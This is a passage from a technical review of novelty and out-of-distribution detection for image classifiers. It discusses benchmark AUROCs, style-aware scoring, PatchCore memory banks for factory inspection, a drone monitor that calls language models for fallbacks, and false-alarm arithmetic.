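| Largest logit | 80.5% | 52.3% | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 51.5% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Largest cosine | 80.7% | 55.4% | 36.3% | 38.0% |
| Virtual logit | 79.8% | 46.4% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
| ASH | 79.5% | 51.5% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| ReAct | 63.4% | 41.4% | 35.0% | 36.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8% | 43.6% | 37.8% | 30.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 59.3% | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

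(ASH and ReAct alter a network's internal activations before computing a score.)

Every detector scored below 50% on sketches and on ImageNet-R. Nearest neighbour did worst on sketches, rating a sketch of a known object as more novel than a photograph of an unknown one in about 74% of pairs.

The newer detectors also lost their advantage over maximum softmax. When the novel images came from another source, OpenImage-O, ASH scored 90.1% and maximum softmax 84.6%. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH scored slightly lower than maximum softmax, and no detector beat maximum softmax by even one point. Much of the earlier gain may have come from differences between the image sources.

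Energy, virtual-logit matching and ReAct flagged known objects in new styles more readily than unknown objects, even when both were at similar measured distances from the training photographs. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky used a separate network to measure how far each ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD image was from its closest ImageNet photograph, then compared groups of images at similar distances. The comparison depends on that network's measure of distance, but it makes it less likely that the detectors flag sketches and drawings more readily simply because they are further from the training photographs than unknown objects are.

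A small change to an image can greatly reduce how familiar detectors rate it. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich, a known class, left the classifier 98% confident of the right answer. Before the zoom, energy, virtual-logit matching and ReAct each rated the photograph as more familiar than 99% of the novel images. Afterwards, the figures were 83.7%, 61.6% and 61.4%, respectively.

Some of this sensitivity doesn't come from training. Detectors applied to five networks with random weights should have performed at chance on every set, because the networks had learned no classes. The detectors did perform at chance on ImageNet-OOD, but they tended to flag blurred images as novel and treat noisy ones as familiar.

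### Should a detector flag a known object?

All these results count an alarm on a known object as an error. Zhang and colleagues defend this by pointing out that a person sorting dogs from cars wouldn't call a dog unknown just because the picture had changed in style or quality. They add that a system that refuses to classify such pictures loses the benefit of a classifier that can handle them.

The classifier often mislabels images of known classes when their appearance is unfamiliar. In Zhang and colleagues' test, ResNet-50 correctly labelled 76.2% of the ordinary known images but only 54.4% of all the known images in the full-spectrum set. A system that accepted all of them would act on many wrong labels. Some researchers therefore prefer failure detection, in which the detector should flag any image that the classifier gets wrong, whatever the reason.

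Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also scored the same detectors on failure detection. With sketches as the known images, this change in scoring alone raised maximum softmax from 46.4% to 76.8% and nearest neighbour from 26.3% to 47.2%, because flagging a misclassified sketch now counted as a success. Maximum softmax was the best of the nine detectors in every failure-detection comparison.

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish malignant from benign skin lesions, using about 25,000 photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They then tested 40 detectors on images with ink or colour charts and counted all of these as OOD, even though the lesions still belonged to the known classes. They did so because accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on images with purple ink and 9 points on those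 with black ink.

Suppose a detector flags 100 lesion photographs with purple ink, and the classifier would have labelled 70 of them correctly. The three definitions judge the same alarms as follows:

| What the detector should flag | Correct alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown classes | 0 | 100 |
| Classifier errors | 30 | 70 |
| Unfamiliar marks on the image | 100 | 0 |

The choice should depend on what happens after an alarm. Flagging all 100 photographs may be sensible if a doctor reviews them, but all 100 alarms are mistakes if an alarm makes the system create a new disease category.

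Most detectors also did better when a mark's colour resembled that of the lesions. Nearest neighbour had an AUROC of about 86% for red ink but 70% for green, purple and black ink, although it did almost equally well on colour charts whether or not their colours were similar to the lesions'. The gap between similar and dissimilar colours averaged 7.1 points for detectors that use a network's internal features and 1.5 for those that rely on its output or last layer of features.

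Anthony and colleagues found the same pattern when they controlled the images more closely. They added small squares to chest X-rays and tested networks trained to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears bright. Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares better than dark ones. When they trained new networks on images with darkened hearts, it detected dark squares better.

They traced the problem partly to directions in feature space along which the training images already vary a lot. Mahalanobis distance gives these directions less weight, and differences in ink colour tended to lie along them. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several detectors. But a full-spectrum test would count accepting a known class in black ink as correct, so a change that improves results on one benchmark could worsen them on the other.

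A detector could avoid some of this conflict by reporting what kind of change it has found. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue for this because a noisy image may need cleaning, while a new class may call for retraining. They also prove that a single score can't always identify the kind of change. Suppose a garden camera gives a novelty score of 0.6 to every badger and to every fox seen from above. If badgers make up 30% of the images at one site and foxes from above make up 30% at another, the scores could have the same distribution at both. Their method takes several measurements while a generative model removes noise from the image, and they report that it can both detect a change and identify its type.

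### Subtracting a style score

Yang, Zhou and Liu tried to remove the effect of style from a single score. Their method, SEM, estimates how probable an image's final features are, p(x), and how probable its style is, p(xₙ). The score is

SEM(x) = log p(x) − log p(xₙ)

and a high score means that the image is familiar.

For example, suppose a known digit in an unusual style has a content probability of 0.2 and a style probability of 0.001, while an unknown letter in the usual style has a content probability of 0.0004 and a style probability of 0.5. Multiplying each pair gives 0.0002, so p(x) can't distinguish the two images. Subtracting the logarithm of the style probability is equivalent to dividing by that probability, which leaves 0.2 for the digit and 0.0004 for the letter.

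The method works only if style and content are independent. For example, if every known picture of a polar bear has a snowy background, snow is evidence of the class as well as part of the style. The method also needs first-layer features that measure style and little else. To improve these features, Yang, Zhou and Liu trained the network further so that ordinary training images had similar first-layer statistics and artificially blended images had different ones.

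These are the average AUROCs for near-OOD images in the full-spectrum tests:

| Known images | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 36.1% | 69.8% | 88.5% |
| Everyday objects and animals | 71.6% | 72.5% | 75.7% |
| Chest X-rays | 21.7% | 80.0% | 97.2% |

The gain was small for everyday objects and animals, where SEM's FPR95 on near-OOD images was still 87%. Most of the success on digits came from p(x), which alone gave 87.3% on near-OOD images. Subtracting style added only 1.2 points there, but it helped more on far-OOD images, raising the average from 60.8% to 69.7%.

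The subtraction can also discard useful evidence. On the ordinary digit test, where an unusual style did indicate a novel image, SEM detected textures with an AUROC of 77.3%, compared with 99.3% for maximum softmax.

### Updating two prototypes during use

Another approach is to let the detector follow changes in appearance as they happen. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, describe a method called DART that keeps two prototypes, one for known inputs and one for novel inputs. Each is an average feature vector. DART processes inputs in batches and needs no labels:

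1. It splits the first batch into probable known and novel inputs using maximum softmax, then averages the features of each group to create the prototypes.
2. In each later batch, it scores every input by its distances to the two prototypes.
3. It splits the batch again using these scores, drops outliers and moves each prototype towards the average of its new group.

The familiarity score is

1 − d_K / (d_K + d_N)

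where d_K is the distance to the known prototype and d_N the distance to the novel one. DART averages this score over several layers of the network.

Suppose one feature describes each image, the known prototype is at 0, and the novel prototype is at 10. An input at 2 scores 0.8. If fog adds 20 to the feature in every image, the input moves to 22, far from both prototypes. Once the prototypes also move by 20, to 20 and 30, the input scores 0.8 again.

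Lee and colleagues tested DART on ImageNet with 15 severe corruptions, applying the same corruption to known and novel images. DART's average AUROC was 89.1%, compared with 80.0% for the next-best method and 72.8% for maximum softmax. Nearest neighbour, which compared the corrupted images with clean training images, scored 37.8%, down from 75.9% without corruption. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, however, DART scored 77.7%, while another method that also updates itself during use scored 83.6%.

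DART needs a steady supply of both known and novel inputs. The main tests used batches of 100 known and 100 novel images. In a separate test, AUROC was 96.5% when half the inputs were known and 93.9% when 80% were, but it fell to 70.3% at 90%. Starting with five balanced batches and updating the prototypes more slowly raised AUROC to 96.2% at 90% known inputs and gave 89.2% at 99%. But a garden camera that records an unknown animal in one image out of 100 would have no natural source of balanced batches. The novel inputs also have to be reasonably alike. When Lee and colleagues mixed all five of their novel datasets, AUROC dropped to 68.1%.

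The appearance of known and novel inputs must also change together, which a full-spectrum test doesn't guarantee. With severe corruption on the known images and mild corruption on the novel ones, AUROC was 0.29%, so DART almost perfectly reversed the two groups. Lee and colleagues suspect that the classifier was less confident about the badly corrupted known images than about the clearer novel ones, so DART's check for swapped prototypes didn't correct the mistake. They consider such a difference unlikely when all the images come from the same environment, but it could still occur if, for example, a robot sees a familiar chair in deep shadow and a new stool in good light.

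### What these tests suggest about exemplar banks

None of these experiments included a bank of exemplar detectors, so we can only infer how their results apply to one. They also tested corruptions and artistic styles much more than viewpoints. The zoomed ostrich was the closest they came to a new viewpoint.

If each detector's score falls with distance from its training example, nearest-neighbour detection is probably the best guide to how a bank of such detectors would behave. The bank would tend to flag a sketch of a known object as novel before a photograph of an unknown one, at least with features from ordinary ImageNet networks. Using DINOv2 features or training with altered images might reduce this problem.

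A background set might help too. In Lee and colleagues' ImageNet tests, relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts a background term, scored 91.0% on clean images, compared with 80.6% for ordinary Mahalanobis distance. On corrupted images, the scores were 50.7% and 26.3%, so even the relative version did no better than chance.

A bank of linear detectors could make the opposite mistake. Suppose all the background images are photographs, and one feature that measures style has a variance of 0.01 among them. If an exemplar is 0.1 above the background mean, its detector gives that feature a weight of 0.1/0.01, or 10, and if it is 0.1 below, the weight is −10. If sketches are 2 above the mean, any sketch gains 20 points from the first detector and loses 20 from the second. The bank keeps the highest score, so it might accept nearly every sketch, whether the object is known or not. Including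 sketches in the background would increase the variance and shrink these weights.

The designer could also store exemplars of known objects in each style the system is likely to encounter, but this multiplies the size of the bank, as storing extra viewpoints does.

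## Evidence from inspection lines, robots and vehicles

A benchmark can't show how often a detector would raise an alarm over months of work, or what people would do about the alarms. Reports from systems in daily use could, but a brief search of published work on factories and Mars rovers found no field report of an exemplar-SVM bank and no error rates for a nearest-neighbour novelty detector in daily use. Most of the evidence comes from datasets that imitate these settings, and the rest from simulations and short demonstrations.

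The closest thing to a field report comes from NASA's Curiosity rover. In *Integrating Novelty Detection Capabilities with MSL Mastcam Operations to Enhance Data Analysis*, Horton, Kerner and colleagues (2021) built novelty maps for the staff who review the rover's pictures, often within five to ten hours of sending its next commands. The method measures each pixel's brightness through six colour filters and scores the pixel by its Mahalanobis distance from the average pixel in about 900 earlier image sequences, without storing individual examples. One map showed a ring of bright dust around a rock; the ring was almost invisible in the ordinary colour picture. But the highest-scoring pixels were usually parts of the rover, and moving shadows also scored highly. The maps were not yet part of the staff's software, and Horton and colleagues called for a longer study of whether they would save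 time.

Other work is further from daily use. *VAD4Space* (2026) built a benchmark from 477 Curiosity images, and *The Cyborg Astrobiologist* (2009) describes outdoor tests of a novelty detector in Spain and Utah. *Quality Inspection of Printed Circuit Board Pin Insertion via Semantic Segmentation* (2026) took its test images from industry, with 148 normal crops of circuit boards and 44 suspected defects. Reviewers confirmed 29 of the suspected defects and excluded the unclear images, which a system on a live inspection line would also have to classify.

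### PatchCore

The circuit-board study used PatchCore, a memory-bank method that Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, designed for factories that have many pictures of good products and few of defects. Unlike the nearest-neighbour detectors that compare whole images, it compares small patches:

1. A network trained on ImageNet turns each picture of a good product into a grid of feature vectors. PatchCore takes them from the middle layers, because the last layers lose local detail and suit ImageNet's classes better than factory parts.
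2. It averages each vector with its neighbours, so that small shifts in position matter less.
3. It collects the vectors from all the pictures and keeps a smaller subset that still covers them.
4. For a new picture, it measures the distance from each patch to the nearest stored patch. The largest of these distances is the picture's score.

In symbols, the score is

s = max over patches p of (min over stored patches m of ‖p − m‖)

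A final adjustment raises the score if the nearest stored patch is itself unusual.

PatchCore chooses the subset by repeatedly adding the patch furthest from those it has already chosen. Suppose each patch has a single feature, the values are 0, 1, 2 and 10, and the bank can hold two patches. Starting from 0, the method adds 10, which leaves no patch more than 2 from a stored one. A random pair would omit 10 half the time, and a later patch with that value would then be at least 8 from the bank. This method keeps rare but normal appearances in the bank, but it also keeps any faulty picture that slipped into the training data.

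A system with a fixed bank of whole-image detectors accepts an input if any detector matches it. PatchCore instead raises an alarm if even one patch of the image has no match. This works well for scratches and missing parts, but a new reflection on a good product can also trigger an alarm.

PatchCore reached an AUROC of up to 99.6% on MVTec AD, a benchmark of 5,354 images covering 15 kinds of product and material. Defect-free examples of one product usually look much alike, so this result is weak evidence about more varied categories, such as badgers or chairs. Even in factories, detectors need more examples when conditions vary more. *PB-IAD* (2025) compared PatchCore with a system built on large pretrained models. PatchCore needed about 60 training images to match that system's basic version in a stable production setting and about 190 in a changing one.

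### Letting an inspector correct the bank

PatchCore stores a list of patches, so a person can correct it by adding to the list. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) simulated this on all 15 MVTec AD categories, using a lighter version of PatchCore with an average AUROC of 93.4%.

The researchers put 70% of the test images in a review pool and held out the rest. In each of up to 30 rounds, a simulated inspector labelled one pool image that the detector had misjudged. If the image was normal, the system added its patches to the bank. If the image had a missed defect, the system deleted the five stored patches nearest to the image's most isolated patch. The held-out images never entered the bank, which matters because an image always looks familiar once the bank contains its own patches. They repeated the test with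 20 random splits.

Adding all 784 patches of each corrected image helped some categories and harmed others. A second version added only the patches that were further from the bank than a typical normal patch. The table gives the AUROC on held-out images before correction and the change after correction, in percentage points.

| Category | Before | All patches added | Only unfamiliar patches added |
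|---|---|---|---|
| Toothbrush | 82.6% | +14.6 | +10.1 |
| Metal nut | 90.0% | +9.8 | +8.9 |
| Zipper | 87.7% | +5.4 | +5.1 |
| Screw | 87.0% | +4.0 | +4.8 |
| Pill | 92.8% | −2.3 | +0.7 |
| Transistor | 96.2% | −2.4 | +0.5 |
| Grid | 86.6% | −4.7 | −3.1 |

Correction helped most where the bank covered normal appearance poorly. The toothbrush bank came from only 60 training images, while every other category had more than 200. Toothbrushes needed about 13 reviews per session, and a single correction could account for nearly all the gain.

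The effect was larger when the bank started with only ten images, or 78 patches. Within 90 reviews, scores improved significantly in 12 of the 15 categories. The score for metal nuts rose from 67.7% to 92.7%, above the 90.0% of an uncorrected bank built from all the training images. The score for capsules rose only from 56.0% to 69.9%, far below the full bank's 94.0%.

Almost all the benefit came from correcting false alarms. In a test on toothbrushes, correcting only missed defects lowered AUROC by 1.3 points. Storing defects in a second bank seriously worsened detection in two of the three categories tested.

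The simulated inspector was always right, but a real one could label a defect as normal and add up to 784 defective patches to a bank of 78. The simulated inspector also saw only images that the detector had got wrong. A real one would have to look through the correct alarms to find the false ones, so the review counts are probably too low.

### Updating a bank on a small device

When a factory adds new products, its detector also needs memory to store data about them. Barusco, Borsatti and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual Anomaly Detection on the Edge*, tested methods for small devices by introducing the MVTec AD categories one after another. PatchCoreCL, an existing method, keeps a separate memory bank for each product and shrinks the old banks whenever it adds one, so the total size stays fixed. It compares each picture with every bank and uses the bank that gives the lowest anomaly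 score.

A faster version, PatchCoreCL++, stores patches in the order in which the covering method chose them, so it can shrink a bank by deleting the least important patches from the end of the list. It also searches only one bank per picture, which it chooses by comparing the picture's features with each product's average.

The table shows results after the last product had arrived. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects caught, and a perfect score is 1. The memory figures include the network.

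| Method and network | Stored patches | Image F1 | Memory | Operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCoreCL, WideResNet-50 | 30,000 | 0.98 | 300 MB | 358 billion |
| PatchCoreCL, MobileNetV2 | 30,000 | 0.95 | 31 MB | 49 billion |
| PatchCoreCL++, MobileNetV2 | 30,000 | 0.96 | 31 MB | 4.2 billion |
| PatchCoreCL++, MobileNetV2 | 10,000 | 0.95 | 12 MB | 2.1 billion |

A useful bank can evidently fit in a few tens of megabytes. The F1 scores are inflated, though, because about 73% of MVTec AD's test images show defects, so flagging every image would give an average F1 of about 0.83. On VisA, another inspection benchmark, the 30,000-patch version of PatchCoreCL++ had an image F1 of 0.88, but its F1 for marking defective pixels was only 0.07, compared with 0.39 on MVTec AD.

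Sharing a fixed amount of memory can also reduce accuracy. *Towards Continual Visual Anomaly Detection in the Medical Domain* (Barusco, Beda and colleagues, 2025) tested PatchCoreCL on six sets of medical images, including brain scans and chest X-rays. Performance on earlier sets fell by less than 1% as new ones were added. But the average image AUROC was 81% with 30,000 patches in total, compared with 99% for six separate models whose combined memory banks were six times as large. The smaller banks may explain the gap, or abnormal images of one organ may have matched the bank for another.

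### A run-time monitor for a drone

*Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) surveys many kinds of run-time monitors, which check a robot's situation while the robot works. One kind stores patterns of neuron activity from training and counts how many neurons differ on a new input.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents a monitor called AESOP. On a drone, an object detector describes the scene in words, such as which objects are on the landing pad. A small language model turns the description into a feature vector, and the monitor compares it with a memory bank of vectors from normal flights. In the simplest version, the novelty score is the negative of the highest cosine similarity. The threshold accepts 95% of the stored observations when each is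 compared with all the others.

After an alarm, a large language model decides whether the drone should continue or carry out a fallback, such as landing elsewhere. Meanwhile, the flight planner keeps the drone on a path from which it can still reach its fallback sites.

On a small onboard computer, describing the scene took 0.025 seconds and computing the vector took 0.028, which allows about 19 checks a second. With step-by-step reasoning, the large models GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 took an average of 3.1 and 18.9 seconds, respectively.

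Sinha and colleagues tested the large models' judgement on written scenes for a simulated air taxi. All the scenes were unusual, but only some were dangerous. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous scenes and 10% of the harmless ones, compared with 82% and 28% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Current models would probably do better.

In 500 simulated drone flights, AESOP always reached the fallback site that the language model chose. A planner that ignored the model's delay reached it in 23% of flights, and one that looked for an escape route only after the danger appeared reached it in 15%. These figures don't measure whether the model chose the right site. The main simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, far less than GPT-4 took in the timing test. At its average speed of 2.5 metres per second, the simulated drone would travel less than 4 metres in 1.5 seconds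 but 47 metres in 18.9 seconds.

False alarms are another problem. If 5% of normal checks raised an alarm, 19 checks a second would produce about 57 alarms a minute. The alarms would tend to cluster because successive views are similar, but the drone could still spend much of its time waiting for the language model. The detector's accuracy depended more on the variety of normal objects in the bank than on the number of stored observations, so recording the same route again may help little.

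### Unknown objects on the road

In road vehicles, an object detector may miss an unknown object entirely, and a novelty detector that scores only the object detector's boxes then can't flag it. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, tested this on photographs of obstacles on roads. A detector trained only on ordinary classes found 142 of 557 unknown objects. After further training on street scenes with artificial objects added, a detector found 474, but it also made 471 false detections.

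There is less evidence from moving vehicles. *Demo Abstract* (2022) describes a small robot driving around a miniature town. Its novelty detector ran alongside lane following and object detection, and could stop the robot when something unfamiliar appeared. The demonstration shows that the detector was fast enough for this task, but not how often it would stop a car unnecessarily on a real road.

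### When an alarm is useful

A detector may correctly flag a novel input that doesn't affect the robot's task. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that designers should judge a detector by its effect on the whole robot. A delivery drone is in little danger if it fails to recognise an unfamiliar species of bird far away, but it may crash if it fails to detect a nearby tree. A novelty score alone can't show which mistake would harm the task.

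The robot must also have something safe to do next, because it always has to take some action. For a flying robot, an emergency landing on a busy road could be worse than flying on. A household robot has an easier choice, since it can leave an unfamiliar object alone rather than risk dropping it. In AESOP's simulations, planners that received the same kind of warning usually failed when they hadn't kept an escape route open. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works out fallback plans during operation, so engineers don't have to specify them all in advance.

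The argument applies to detectors meant to prevent harm, but the scientists reviewing Curiosity's pictures want the detector to find strange, harmless rocks.

### The arithmetic of rare novelties

Abbas and colleagues estimate that a detector with an AUROC of 99.6% would misclassify 200 of 50,000 images a day. They treat AUROC as if it were accuracy, but the actual number of errors depends on the threshold and on how often defects occur.

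Suppose a system checks 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are novel. If its threshold accepts 95% of the 99,900 known inputs, it raises false alarms on the other 4,995. If it also catches 80 of the novel inputs, only 1.6% of its 5,075 alarms are correct. For half the alarms to be correct with the same 80 catches, the system could raise only 80 false alarms, so it would have to accept 99.92% of known inputs.

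Unseen variation makes such a strict threshold much less effective. Suppose 2% of known inputs show views that the stored examples don't cover, and the detector flags 60% of these at either threshold below. The detector still catches 80 novel inputs in every case.

| Covered views flagged | Known inputs with unseen views | False alarms, covered views | False alarms, unseen views | Alarms that are correct |
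|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 4,995 | 0 | 1.6% |
| 5% | 2% | 4,895 | 1,199 | 1.3% |
| 0.1% | None | 100 | 0 | 44% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 98 | 1,199 | 5.8% |

The unseen views make little difference at the loose threshold, but they cause more than 90% of the false alarms at the strict one. A designer who sets the threshold with images much like the stored ones would expect 44% of alarms to be correct, but only about 6% would be. Changing conditions cause the same problem in factories. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) notes the emphasis in a newer benchmark, MVTec AD 2, on how hard it is to maintain a threshold when conditions change.

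A second check can remove some false alarms. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) cites a system in which an SVM checked the patches flagged by an anomaly detector, raising F1 from 46% to 78%. The paper also warns that filtering too aggressively can hide real defects.

### What adding false alarms to the bank can repair

Adding each false alarm to the bank works best when the same views recur. If the 1,199 alarms from unseen views came from 30 recurring views, such as a few chairs seen from below, storing those 30 could prevent most repeats. If every view were different, storing them might prevent few later alarms.

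With plain nearest-neighbour distance, adding an entry to the bank can reduce an input's distance to the bank but can't increase it. At a fixed threshold, a new entry can therefore stop false alarms without causing new ones. But it can't make the detector flag a novel input that it already misses, and it may make the detector miss one that it used to flag. A missed novel input doesn't raise an alarm, so nobody reviewing the alarms would learn about it.

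Some errors come from the features a detector uses. In one MVTec AD defect, two wires in a cable have swapped places. Each patch looks normal by itself, so adding more normal patches won't reveal the fault. The 2022 paper by Sinha and colleagues cautions that retraining a model on data collected during use may not fix very rare failures, and may leave the model relying on misleading associations, such as recognising a pan by the kitchen around it.

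An exemplar-SVM bank would need a new, separately calibrated detector for each correction. Each new detector might also accept unknown objects, so an inspector would need to test the enlarged bank on unknown objects as well as on the view the detector was meant to fix.
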